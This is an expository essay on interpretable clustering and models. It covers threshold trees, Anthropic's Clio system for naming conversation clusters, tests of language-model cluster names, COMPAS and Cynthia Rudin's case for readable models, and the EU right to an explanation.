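They tested it on four data sets with known classes and measured agreement with those classes using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. On 210 wheat kernels of three varieties, the method found three clusters using one feature and scored 0.61. A standard tree fitted to k-means clusters had four clusters and three levels, and scored 0.50. Part of the gain in simplicity is only in presentation, since two ordinary thresholds on the same feature would produce the same three intervals.

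A simple tree can also describe poor clusters. On 845 vehicle silhouettes, the method again used one feature and three clusters, while the standard tree had eight clusters and three levels. But its agreement with the four actual vehicle types was only 0.11, compared with 0.07 for the standard tree. Few readers would understand the one feature it used, "scaled variance along the minor axis". The method also took up to 87 seconds with 18 features because it had to list so many combinations, compared with less than a second on the three smaller data sets.

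### SpEx, for clusters without centres

IMM can count mistakes only if each cluster has a centre, and some clustering methods don't produce centres. Spectral clustering, for example, follows chains of neighbouring items, so it can find two interlocking crescents that k-means would cut across. *SPEX* (Argov and Wagner, 2025) describes a method that fits a threshold tree to any clustering. The method links every pair of items in the same cluster, then looks for thresholds that cut few links relative to the size of the groups they create. A variant needs no existing clustering and instead links each item to its 20 nearest neighbours.

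Argov and Wagner compared SpEx with CART, another standard decision-tree program. They used the same adjusted Rand index to measure how well each grouping agreed with the true classes:

| Data | Features | Spectral clusters | SpEx tree | CART tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 measurements | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Dry beans | 16 measurements | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Handwritten digits | 512 numbers from an image model | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
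| Newsgroup messages | 768 numbers from a language model | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The trees lost little of the agreement on the flowers and beans but most of it on the digits and messages, where CART did hardly better than chance. Argov and Wagner trace CART's weakness to its scoring, which rewards a threshold for separating items from different clusters but does not penalise it for splitting a cluster. ID3 failed on the outliers in much the same way.

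SpEx's own losses probably come more from the features. The lower two rows use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces so that similar images or texts get similar lists. If the differences between groups are spread thinly over hundreds of these numbers, no short series of single-feature tests can capture them, as in the example with 100 features. SpEx also has no worst-case guarantee, and Argov and Wagner found that an improved version of IMM was generally better for ordinary k-means clusters.

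### Explaining clusters through a classifier

A tree small enough to read usually changes the clusters at least slightly. An analyst who wants to keep the original clusters can instead explain a classifier that predicts cluster membership. Connor and colleagues tested this approach on artificial clusters, giving each one 500 items and between 10 and 100 features. Two to four features carried a pattern that 80% of the items followed.

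Their most reliable technique used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. To rank the features, they shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much worse the forest's predictions got. On average, 88% to 100% of the relevant features ranked at the top, depending on the pattern. But the scores of relevant and irrelevant features were often so close that an analyst who didn't already know which features were relevant could not have told where in the ranking they ended.

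LIME's explanations could be misleading as well as incomplete. In one cluster, two features rose and fell together, and in another, one feature rose as the other fell. For both clusters, LIME's two strongest rules were that each feature was low, so a doctor who read them would get the same description of opposite patterns. Connor and colleagues tested only artificial data, but real clusters would hardly be easier to interpret, since nobody would know which pattern to look for.

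A threshold tree also tests features one at a time, so it would have trouble describing these patterns too. Its advantage is that the tree's rule is what puts an item in its cluster, so the explanation can't differ from the actual reason, whereas a classifier may predict membership correctly for reasons that have little to do with how the clusters formed. But this holds only if the analyst uses the tree's clusters. If a company keeps its k-means clusters and shows customers the tree as an explanation, the tree becomes a post-hoc account, and it is wrong for every item that IMM counted as a mistake, which would be one point in six in the six-point example.

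For this reason, the tree seems the better choice when its clusters fit the data almost as well as those from k-means and people will act on the groups. When the tree's clusters fit much worse, the analyst has to choose between good k-means clusters with an uncertain explanation and worse tree clusters with an exact one.

### What a threshold rule leaves out

A rule defines who belongs to a cluster, but someone still has to look at the members and interpret what the group means. That interpretation can be wrong even though the rule is exact. For example, a cluster defined by "more than 10 purchases and younger than 35" could consist of students furnishing their first flat, or people who buy things to resell.

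A precise rule does not show that the group is real. K-means finds clusters even in random numbers, and IMM would describe those clusters with equally precise thresholds. If a threshold falls between 10 and 11 purchases, someone with 10 and someone with 11 also get different descriptions, although they may have more in common with each other than with most members of their own clusters.

The rule is also only as understandable as its features. A reader can make sense of age, income or the presence of a word in a message, but "pixel 412 is darker than 0.3" means almost nothing, because the same pixel may show sky in one photograph and a dog in another. The numbers in an embedding usually have no stated meaning either, so a tree built on them would be hard to understand even if it fitted the clusters perfectly.

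Google's FLoC cohorts had this problem in an extreme form. Google's server divided users digit by digit, and each digit recorded whether one total was above or below zero, so the process amounted to building a threshold tree. Every cohort therefore had a complete and faithful rule of 13 to 20 tests. But the totals were sums of random-looking numbers, so no one could have learned from the rule whether the cohort's members liked gardening.

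## Clio and clusters named by a language model

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, built a system called Clio to find out what people use Claude for. Clio sorts conversations into clusters with k-means, and a language model then reads part of each cluster and writes a name for it, such as "Roleplay as Dungeon Master for tabletop RPG adventures". Tamkin, McCain and colleagues published the design in *Clio* in December 2024.

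A name written by a language model is readable even for a cluster of embeddings, unlike a threshold rule. But the model writes the name after the cluster is formed, so the name may fit the members badly.

### How Clio groups and names conversations

Anthropic already had the conversations, but users send millions of messages a day, many of them personal, so its staff could not simply read them. Clio processes a sample of them as follows:

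1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user was asking for. Its instructions limit the answer to two sentences and forbid names, places and other identifying details.
2. Another model turns each summary into an embedding of 768 numbers.
3. K-means groups the embeddings, often into thousands of clusters.
4. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, receives 50 random summaries from a cluster and the 50 summaries outside it that lie closest to its centre. It writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words, which should fit the first set and not the second.
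5. The larger model then builds a hierarchy. It looks at about 40 similar clusters at a time, proposes broader categories, merges duplicates and assigns each cluster to one category. Finally it renames each category to suit the clusters it received, and repeats the process until only a few dozen or fewer remain at the top.
6. Before analysts see the results, Clio drops clusters with too few users or conversations, and a model removes any cluster whose description contains private information.

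Even with these filters, summaries may leak private details.

The question used in the first step affects which conversations are grouped together. A poem about tax law may be grouped with questions about tax if the first-step question is about the topic, or with other poems if it is about what the user wanted Claude to do.

The number of clusters matters too, because Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations form a continuous range rather than separate groups. They don't publish the number because it could help people who misuse Claude keep their activity too small to form its own cluster.

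At the lowest level, a cluster's name is a post-hoc explanation, because k-means forms the cluster before the model names it. At higher levels, the model writes the category names first and then sorts clusters into them, so the names partly determine which clusters are grouped together.

Tamkin and colleagues show some of Clio's results for WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI models. One user asked why a team in an online game would want to play ranked matches while the top teams were online. Clio put the question in "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings", which fits well. The top-level category above it was "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment", which is too broad for a reader to guess the question from. Another top-level category, "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", contained both a question about metaphysics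 and a request for help with a graphics processor.

Anthropic used the lower-level clusters to detect misuse. In one large cluster that Clio found, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated and removed them. Staff used the cluster's name only to decide where to look. For this kind of work, Anthropic turns off the size limits and the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace a cluster back to its accounts. Tamkin and colleagues call Clio's results preliminary, and Anthropic did not automatically ban anyone based on a cluster.

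### Anthropic's tests in 2024

In its best-known result, Clio recovered the topics of artificial conversations with 94% accuracy. The researchers chose 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude write 19,476 conversations about them in 15 languages. Clio summarised the conversations, grouped them into clusters and named the clusters without seeing the categories. The researchers then gave it the 20 true categories and had it assign each cluster to one of them. Random guessing would have been right 5% of the time. On a similar set of harmful conversations in 18 categories, accuracy was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's tendency to avoid writing and processing such material.

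This test covers several steps together, since a bad summary or a misleading name can put conversations in the wrong category. But it is easier than Clio's real task, because nobody has a list of true categories for real conversations. The names also only had to be precise enough to choose among 20 broad subjects. A cluster about index funds would still be assigned to "financial planning" if its name were just "Answer questions about money".

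The researchers also had Clio generate its own top-level categories for the same data and compared these with the true ones, without calculating an overall score. Most of the generated categories were sensible, but Clio put a large share of the conversations about geopolitics in "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

The researchers checked samples from real conversations by hand. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. In most of the errors, the summary of a long conversation left out some of the user's requests. They also reviewed 183 clusters containing 5,904 conversations. The names were accurate for 99% of the clusters from ordinary use and 96% of those from conversations that safety filters had flagged. On average, about 3% of a cluster's conversations did not clearly belong in it. These results are good, but a reviewer who checks only for accuracy will also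 approve a very broad name.

Since 2024, newer models have replaced the ones Clio used, and researchers elsewhere have tested similar systems. Clio uses an algorithm to form the groups and a language model only to describe them, and one finding supports this design. In *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) took 100 published reviews that had divided a research literature into clusters, and compared six ways of using a language model to do the same. The model's descriptions were close in meaning to the human ones, but it was unreliable when it had to form the clusters itself. It did best when a standard algorithm had already grouped the papers by their citations or shared references.

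### Matching items to names

A stricter check is to give someone an item and a list of cluster names, and ask which name the item belongs under. An accurate but vague name should do badly, because it will also seem to fit items from other clusters.

Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*, tested names that ChatGPT gave to clusters of research papers in four fields. ChatGPT named each cluster from its twelve most distinctive terms, its three most common journals and the titles of its three most prominent papers, as measured by citations. A member of the research team then saw the journals and titles and chose among four names, three of which came from random other clusters. The table shows how often that person chose correctly for 50 clusters per field, both with the names and with lists of the twelve terms in their place.

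| Field | Name by ChatGPT | List of terms |
|---|---|---|
| Plant biology | 78% | 70% |
| Cancer research | 82% | 90% |
| Artificial intelligence | 90% | 92% |
| Psychology | 82% | 94% |

Guessing would give 25%, so the names were clearly informative, although the lists did better in three fields. The team found the names quicker to use. With the lists, they mostly looked for a word that also appeared in a title, such as "abscisic" (from abscisic acid, a plant hormone), which didn't require understanding the subject.

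The test was lenient in two ways. It used the same titles and journals that ChatGPT had used to write the names, so it didn't show whether a name fits the rest of the cluster. The wrong options also came from random clusters in the field, which are usually easier to rule out than close neighbours.

Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025) used a harder test in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*. To find which subjects were missing from the recordings used to train speech models, they divided texts into 64 clusters and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet name them. For each cluster, they gave the model the texts closest to the centre and some from neighbouring clusters, and it wrote a title, a description and criteria for what to include or exclude. They then gave it texts that had not been used in the naming, one at a time, and it had to pick the right cluster from all 64. It was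 correct 56% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing.

So the names were far better than nothing, but they led to the wrong cluster for almost half of the texts. The share of bad names could be smaller, because some texts probably lay near a boundary between clusters, where even a good name would not show which cluster was right, and the model may have misapplied some names. An accuracy of 56% would be enough to give an analyst a rough picture of a large collection, but not to decide what a particular text is about.

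### Spotting the intruder

Another test checks whether a cluster has a common theme for a name to describe. A judge sees several members of the cluster and one item from outside it, and tries to pick out the intruder. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues introduced the idea in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009) for topic models, which find sets of words that tend to occur in the same documents.

Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, applied it to clusters of sentences from book reviews. They gave the language model GPT-4.1 four sentences from one cluster and one from another, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. They varied both how they picked the four members and where the intruder came from:

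| Members shown | Intruder from a random cluster | Intruder from the nearest cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the centre | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| Chosen at random | 77.4% | 72.4% |

Taking the intruder from the nearest cluster made little difference to the score, but replacing central members with random ones lowered it by 17 to 22 percentage points. The clusters were therefore much less uniform than their central members, although random members still had enough in common for the model to do far better than chance.

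This is a problem for any name based on central examples. Majer and colleagues labelled each cluster by topic and sentiment after showing a model only the cluster's five most central sentences. One cluster was about books that people are supposed to read before they die. Most of the sentences in the test recommended the book, but one reviewer was puzzled to see it on such lists. GPT-4.1 picked that reviewer's sentence as the intruder, although it belonged to the cluster. A label such as "recommends the book as essential reading" would fit most of the sentences but misdescribe that reviewer's.

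Prominent examples can mislead in the same way as central ones. When Murray and colleagues gave ChatGPT only the titles of the most cited papers, it produced more names that were too vague. In one cancer cluster, cardiology terms were common overall but absent from the most cited titles.

Clio's random sample of 50 summaries is a better basis for a name, but it can still miss small subgroups. If 2% of the conversations in a large cluster are about a different topic, the sample will include none of them about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). An analyst looking for misuse might then skip the cluster because its name sounds harmless. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that broad labels can hide important subtopics and Clio is not suited to finding rare behaviour.

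### Checking descriptions by entailment

Researchers can also check whether each member of a cluster entails the description, meaning that the description follows from the member's text. If the description is "Write Python code for a board game", a request for a chess program in Python entails all of it, while a request for a chess program in Java entails the board game part but not the Python part.

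Balakrishnan, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *COMPREHEND*. They argue that the names produced by Clio and similar systems are usually too general. They tested one of these systems, EvalTree, which also combines k-means with names from a language model, on 256 real requests from users. For each cluster, another model estimated how much of the description followed from randomly chosen members, and how much of the members' important content the description kept. It also scored the most similar request outside the cluster, which gives a measure of how well the description separates neighbours:

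$$\text{specificity} = \text{entailment by members} - \text{entailment by the nearest outsider}$$

The researchers compared EvalTree's usual short phrases with longer phrases from the same system and with descriptions from their own method, COMPREHEND:

| | EvalTree, short | EvalTree, long | COMPREHEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 5.7 | 19.4 | 21.6 |
| Description entailed by members | 36% | 30% | 56% |
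| Members' content kept | 23% | 42% | 49% |
| Specificity (percentage points) | 13 | 17 | 33 |

On average, members entailed 36% of the description written with short phrases and the nearest outsider entailed 23%, so the phrases did little to distinguish members from nearby outsiders. Longer phrases preserved more of the members' content but added details that were untrue of some members. Newer naming models didn't solve the problem. The short phrases in the table came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two other recent models, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored almost the same on entailment.

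COMPREHEND improves the descriptions by changing how the groups form. It pairs each request with a similar one and has a model write down only what both ask for. It then pairs these descriptions in the same way until one is left. The model never has to find a common theme in a large, varied group, and a detail that applies to only one request in a pair should drop out.

The scores don't apply directly to Clio, which shows its naming model the neighbouring summaries and adds a two-sentence description to each name. The scores also come from a language model, so Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people to rate 30 of COMPREHEND's descriptions against the two items directly beneath each one and a similar item from outside. On average, people judged that the items beneath a description supported 66% of it and the outside item supported 59%, so even these more detailed descriptions fitted a close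 neighbour almost as well as a member.

The raters often disagreed. The correlation between two people's entailment scores was only 0.12, or 0.31 after the researchers removed borderline answers. The language model's scores correlated more strongly with the average human rating, at 0.43 with borderline answers included. Entailment scores therefore seem useful for comparing methods over many clusters, but not for judging a single name.

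### Fluent names for groups with nothing in common

K-means returns as many groups as the user requests, even from random numbers, and a language model can write a fluent name for any of them. Clio's published instructions ask for a name in every case. They also supply the start of the model's reply, with a promise of a "clear, precise, and accurate summary and name". They don't tell the model it can answer that the summaries have nothing in common.

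A model can give a cluster a name that fits only some of its members, which an entailment check should expose, or a name so broad that nothing contradicts it. "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields" would pass most accuracy checks, including entailment, because almost any conversation with Claude would entail it. It should fail a matching test, since items from every other cluster would also match it, and its specificity should be close to zero. The intruder test can reveal the problem before anybody writes a name, because a better name won't help if judges can't tell random members of a cluster from an outsider.

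Analysts could also test the naming step by mixing summaries from many different clusters into fake groups and having the model name those too. If the fake groups' names scored nearly as well as the real ones, a high score would be weak evidence that the real clusters had a theme. The test would be cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that naming the 1,000 lowest-level clusters accounted for less than $4 of the roughly $49 cost of a Clio run on 100,000 conversations, at 2024 prices.

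## COMPAS and the choice of an interpretable model

COMPAS is a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Unlike a cluster, it has a stated meaning, so nobody has to find a name for it. But its owner keeps the formula secret, and a defendant with a high score can't find out what raised it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) uses COMPAS as a central example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, where she argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models from the start instead of explaining black boxes afterwards.

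### ProPublica's analysis

*Understanding risk with FOTRES* describes how the main version of COMPAS works. After an arrest, the defendant answers 137 questions, such as whether their parents have ever been in prison and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. COMPAS converts the answers into two scores from 1 to 10, one for the risk of violent offences and one for the risk of reoffending in general. Scores up to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. According to *Psychological AI*, US courts have consulted COMPAS for more than a million defendants.

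In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the COMPAS scores of over 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who reoffended within two years. According to *Algorithmic fairness*, Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been wrongly rated higher-risk. Among defendants who reoffended, COMPAS had wrongly rated white people low-risk almost twice as often as Black people. The company behind COMPAS replied that the scores were fair because defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race.

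Both statements can be true. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of the people labelled high-risk and 30% of those labelled low-risk reoffend. In the first group, 80 people out of 100 are labelled high-risk. Of the 46 who don't reoffend, 32 (70%) had that label. In the second group, only 40 out of 100 are labelled high-risk, and of the 58 who don't reoffend, 16 (28%) had that label. People with the same label reoffend at the same rate in both groups, yet those who don't reoffend are far more likely to be labelled high-risk in the first group. This happens when the groups reoffend at different overall rates, as they did in Broward County. In the version of the data used in *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning*, the rate was about 55% for Black defendants and 41% for everyone else.

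### Why outsiders could not tell what the score used

Error rates don't show which facts went into a score. To find out whether race did, ProPublica fitted the COMPAS scores with a linear model, which adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each fact about a defendant. Race still made a difference in this model after accounting for age and criminal history, so ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin considers that conclusion unjustified because COMPAS does not appear to be linear.

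A small example shows what can go wrong. Imagine a secret rule that gives 8 points to anyone under 25 and 2 points to everyone else. We see the scores of three people: a 20-year-old from group A with 8 points, a 40-year-old from group A with 2, and a 30-year-old from group B with 2. The following linear model reproduces all three scores exactly:

$$\text{score} = 14 - 0.3 \times \text{age} - 3 \times (\text{1 if in group B, otherwise 0})$$

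The secret rule uses only age. The linear model can't represent the rule's sudden drop at 25, so it compensates with a group term, which makes it look as if members of group B get a 3-point discount. An explanation can therefore match every known output and still be unfaithful to the rule.

This doesn't prove that COMPAS ignored race. Rudin thinks the score may have depended on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history, but she had not seen the formula either. The simplest test would have been to enter the same defendant twice with one answer changed, but outsiders may be unable to run a proprietary system.

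Rudin concludes from the published documentation that COMPAS is a black box only because it is secret, not because it is too complicated. Experts designed it without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and people could probably understand the formula if the company published it. Publishing it would then remove the need for an explanation method.

### Rudin's argument against explained black boxes

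Rudin objects to post-hoc methods such as LIME mainly because their explanations must sometimes be wrong. If an explanation matched the black box in every case, we could use it to make the decisions instead. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a defendant cannot tell whether her case is one of them.

This argument is strong against a simple model meant to stand in for the whole black box, but weaker against narrower statements. "You would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt" can be exactly true of a black box, and the lender can check it by rerunning the model. Rudin instead objects to such counterfactual explanations because several changes might each be enough to get the loan, and the lender doesn't know which would be easiest for this applicant.

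She also points to practical problems with COMPAS that a readable model would reduce:

- The score does not take into account how serious the current offence is. Judges are supposed to add that themselves, but some may not know it is missing, and nobody can work out how much to add to a score whose formula is secret.
- Staff make typing errors. With 130 entries and an error rate of 1% per entry, about 73% of questionnaires would contain at least one mistake, and the defendant can't tell whether it mattered.

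Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes predict better than interpretable models when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or income. Many people accept these problems because they assume that black boxes are more accurate. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an interpretable model, which they found was as accurate as a black box, and won a prize.

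Readability can even improve accuracy, because people notice mistakes in the data. In Scallan's interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin described trying to predict failures in New York's power grid, where a black box recommended repairs that made no sense. After she switched to simple models, the engineers could see what was wrong with the models and the data, and the corrected versions predicted better than the black boxes.

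### A rule list as accurate as COMPAS

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a group that included Rudin, looked for a readable alternative to COMPAS. They used ProPublica's data and an algorithm called CORELS, which produced this model for predicting arrest within two years:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 years old and male, predict arrest.
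2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This kind of model is called a rule list, and the first rule that applies decides the case. The model predicts that a 30-year-old with three prior offences will not be arrested, but that one with four will be. A lawyer who has the list and the client's record can check the prediction in a minute. She can also see what to object to, for instance that the model predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a woman of the same age with no record.

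CORELS looks for the list that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so the algorithm builds them one rule at a time and calculates the best result that each unfinished list could still achieve. If that is worse than the best complete list found so far, it discards the unfinished list and everything that begins with it. When nothing remains to check, the search has proved that no better list exists among those built from the candidate rules. Ordinary decision-tree programs give no such guarantee, because they settle each split before looking at the next.

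Other researchers reached a similar result with an even simpler model. Dressel and Farid (2018) predicted reoffending from only two features, a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. They also recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants, an experiment that *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes. All the results are close together:

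| Predictor | Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 137 questions | 65% to 66% |
| CORELS rule lists | Age, sex, prior offences | 66.5% |
| Dressel and Farid's model | Age, previous convictions | 67% |
| People recruited online | Short descriptions | 62% |

None of them is very accurate. In the *Shapley* paper's data, predicting "no reoffending" for every defendant would have been right 52% of the time. The comparison also somewhat favours the simple models, because researchers fitted them to defendants from Broward County, whereas COMPAS was a general product. Even so, it is good evidence that COMPAS's secrecy and 137 questions did not make it more accurate in that county.

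A readable list can still be unfair. Rudin reports that the CORELS model and COMPAS had similar rates of false positives and false negatives in Broward County. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so replacing COMPAS with the CORELS model would probably have left much of the imbalance that ProPublica found. Angelino and colleagues also warn against basing policy on such lists, which treat jailing a harmless person and releasing a dangerous one as equally bad.

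Readable models can also give probabilities. Rudin includes a scoring system, again produced by an algorithm, that adds or subtracts one point for each of five facts about age and earlier arrests. A 22-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, gets 2 points, which corresponds to a 73% chance of another arrest within three years. A judge who knows something that isn't in the data can at least see which facts the score already counts.

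### Why a simple model often exists

The Broward result might have been luck. Rudin offers a general reason to expect more like it, based on what statisticians call the Rashomon set, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. This is the set of all models that predict about as well as the best one:

$$\{\, f \in F : \text{error}(f) \le \text{error}(f^{*}) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

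F is the collection of models under consideration, f* is the most accurate of them, and ε is the loss of accuracy we are willing to ignore. The argument is that real data are too limited and noisy to single out one model as the best, so many different models end up in the set. If the set is large and varied, a simpler model can probably imitate one of the models in it closely, and will then be nearly as accurate as f*.

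The *Shapley* study set aside 721 defendants from the Broward data for testing. With a sample that size, a model that is right 66% of the time will typically score about 1.8 percentage points too high or too low by chance, so the differences between COMPAS and the simple models are too small to mean much. The same researchers easily generated 350 nearly optimal models from six facts about each defendant.

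In 2018 the second part was a plausible conjecture. Rudin told Scallan in August 2026 that she and her collaborators had since proved, in several results, that simple models perform as well as complex ones under very general conditions when the data are noisy. She said the data for loan decisions, criminal risk and many healthcare problems are noisy and can't support a complicated model.

However, the argument depends on the records being noisy. For example, a lamp might light whenever an odd number of eight switches are up. Anyone who ignores even one switch can do no better than guess, so if the records are clean, every accurate model must use all eight. A list of if-then rules would have to spell out many combinations, so no short list would be accurate. Whether a pattern is simple also depends on the form of the model, since "an odd number are up" is a simple description that a rule list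 can't express briefly.

A large Rashomon set also means that equally accurate models can disagree about individuals, so whether a particular defendant counts as dangerous may depend on which model somebody happened to choose. The reasons can differ too because, as Rudin pointed out to Scallan, a feature may be important in one good model and irrelevant in another. She sees this mainly as an opportunity, because people can pick a model that is also readable or meets a fairness requirement. That seems right, but it makes the choice partly political, and defendants can debate that choice only if they can see the model.

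### Images and language

Rudin's claim about accuracy applies mainly to tabular data, where each column already means something. Images consist of pixels, which are poorly suited to short rules, just as they were to threshold trees. She acknowledges that complex neural networks have a large advantage on images.

For images, Rudin's group developed a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble those of known sparrows, and the prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they replace. But a neural network still determines what counts as similar. A reader can see that two throats matched, but not necessarily whether colour, shape or lighting made them match, so the network is less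 readable than a rule list.

Language is harder still. In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released a language model with eight billion parameters, which it called "inherently interpretable" in *Steerling-8B* (2026). The company first used software to label more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text with over 33,000 concepts, such as "state elections" or "Mediterranean cuisine". It then trained the model to build its final activation, the list of numbers from which it predicts a token, out of three parts: the labelled concepts, about 100,000 further concepts that emerged in training, and a residual for everything else. The last step only adds these parts up, so the score ℓ of any candidate token y is exactly

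$$\ell_y = \sum_{c} \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) that of the residual. Suppose the word "goal" scores 5.0, of which 3.1 comes from a football concept, 1.1 from other concepts and 0.8 from the residual. If an engineer removes the football concept at this step, the score falls by exactly 3.1. A post-hoc explanation can't usually promise that.

The formula covers only the final step, not how the billions of earlier calculations activated the football concept. In Guide Labs' technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) say they don't claim that people can understand the entire model. They also warn that a concept may contain more than its label suggests. If the "sports" concept also carries information about gender, its contribution to the score will be correct, but a reader who relies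 on the label will misunderstand it.

Guide Labs reports that over 84% of the contributions to token scores come from concepts. That figure includes the concepts that emerged in training. Nobody had labelled these beforehand, so they have the same problem as unnamed clusters. The model can also show which training texts most resemble its output, but Madsen and colleagues don't claim that those texts caused the output.

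Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven standard benchmarks, according to the results table in Guide Labs' online summary of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). It beat two older models trained with about twice as much computing power. But LLaDA 8B, which used about as much as those two, scored 61.8, and OLMo 2 7B, which used about four times as much as Steerling-8B, scored 67.3. These models differ in many other ways, so the company's controlled test is more informative. Guide Labs trained models of many sizes with and without the concept layer and found a small loss in performance that did not grow with scale. If this holds for much larger models, developers could accept the loss, but in return they would get a model that is still a black box except for its last step.

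### Proposals to require interpretable models

Rudin suggested banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. She also described a milder rule that would require an organisation introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who writes the newsletter *Gargant'IA*, made a similar proposal in November 2026. Guillaud (2026) quotes him in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* as saying that lawmakers could require operators of automated systems to use interpretable models, at least where these perform as well as black boxes. He thinks the obstacle is commercial, because nobody will pay for a few conditions they could apply in their head.

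COMPAS would have had trouble under any of these rules, but only because ProPublica had obtained the scores and matched them with later arrests. Without such data, outsiders can't show that an equally good simple model exists, and a company that sells a black box has little reason to look for one. Rudin's milder version handles this best, because it requires the organisation to do the search. Somebody would also have to decide how small a difference in accuracy counts as "equally well", which matters when chance alone can shift the results by a percentage point or two.

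### Do people decide better with a readable model?

A judge usually makes the final decision, so a readable model might help her follow good predictions and reject bad ones. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group saw how much each feature added to the price, and the other half saw only the prediction. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same prediction, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

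People who saw the inside of the two-feature model understood it in the sense that they were clearly better at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments, participants with a model did better than those without one, but worse than they would have done by copying its predictions.

More surprisingly, participants who could see inside a model corrected a bad prediction less than those who saw a black box. The prediction was for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models priced it far too high because they added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see that figure had the information they needed to spot the mistake. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the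 US average.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. Two further experiments support this. When participants had to estimate every price before they saw a model, those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When an on-screen note marked an apartment as unusual, the disadvantage of the readable models almost disappeared. In the first two experiments, participants who saw all the workings of the eight-feature model, and so had the most information, made the largest errors on ordinary apartments.

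Judges may pay more attention than online volunteers guessing house prices, because someone's freedom is at stake. But they have limited time for each case, and COMPAS gave them no feedback like that in the participants' training, which showed the true price after every guess. The results are a good reason to test a readable score on judges before assuming that it improves their decisions. They have less bearing on Rudin's other reasons for wanting a readable score, because nobody in the experiments had to find a typing error in their own file, or examine the model and decide whether a court should use it.

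## CK v Dun and Bradstreet Austria and the right to an explanation

A defendant with a high COMPAS score can't find out what raised it. In the European Union, if a company rejects someone because of an automated credit score, that person has a right to an explanation. The EU's highest court confirmed this in 2025, in a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract.

A mobile operator in Austria refused a contract to a customer known in the court papers as CK. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which had found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that anything beyond what it had already told her was a trade secret.

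D&B had sent CK a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data about her had "equal weighting". This reveals little. Suppose a score is the average of ratings from 0 to 100 for age, sex and address, and the operator requires at least 60. An applicant rated 90, 70 and 5 scores 55, so the operator refuses her. The factors do count equally, but she can't tell from this that her address was the problem.

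The explanation D&B gave CK also seemed false. D&B told her that her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had refused her as a bad risk.

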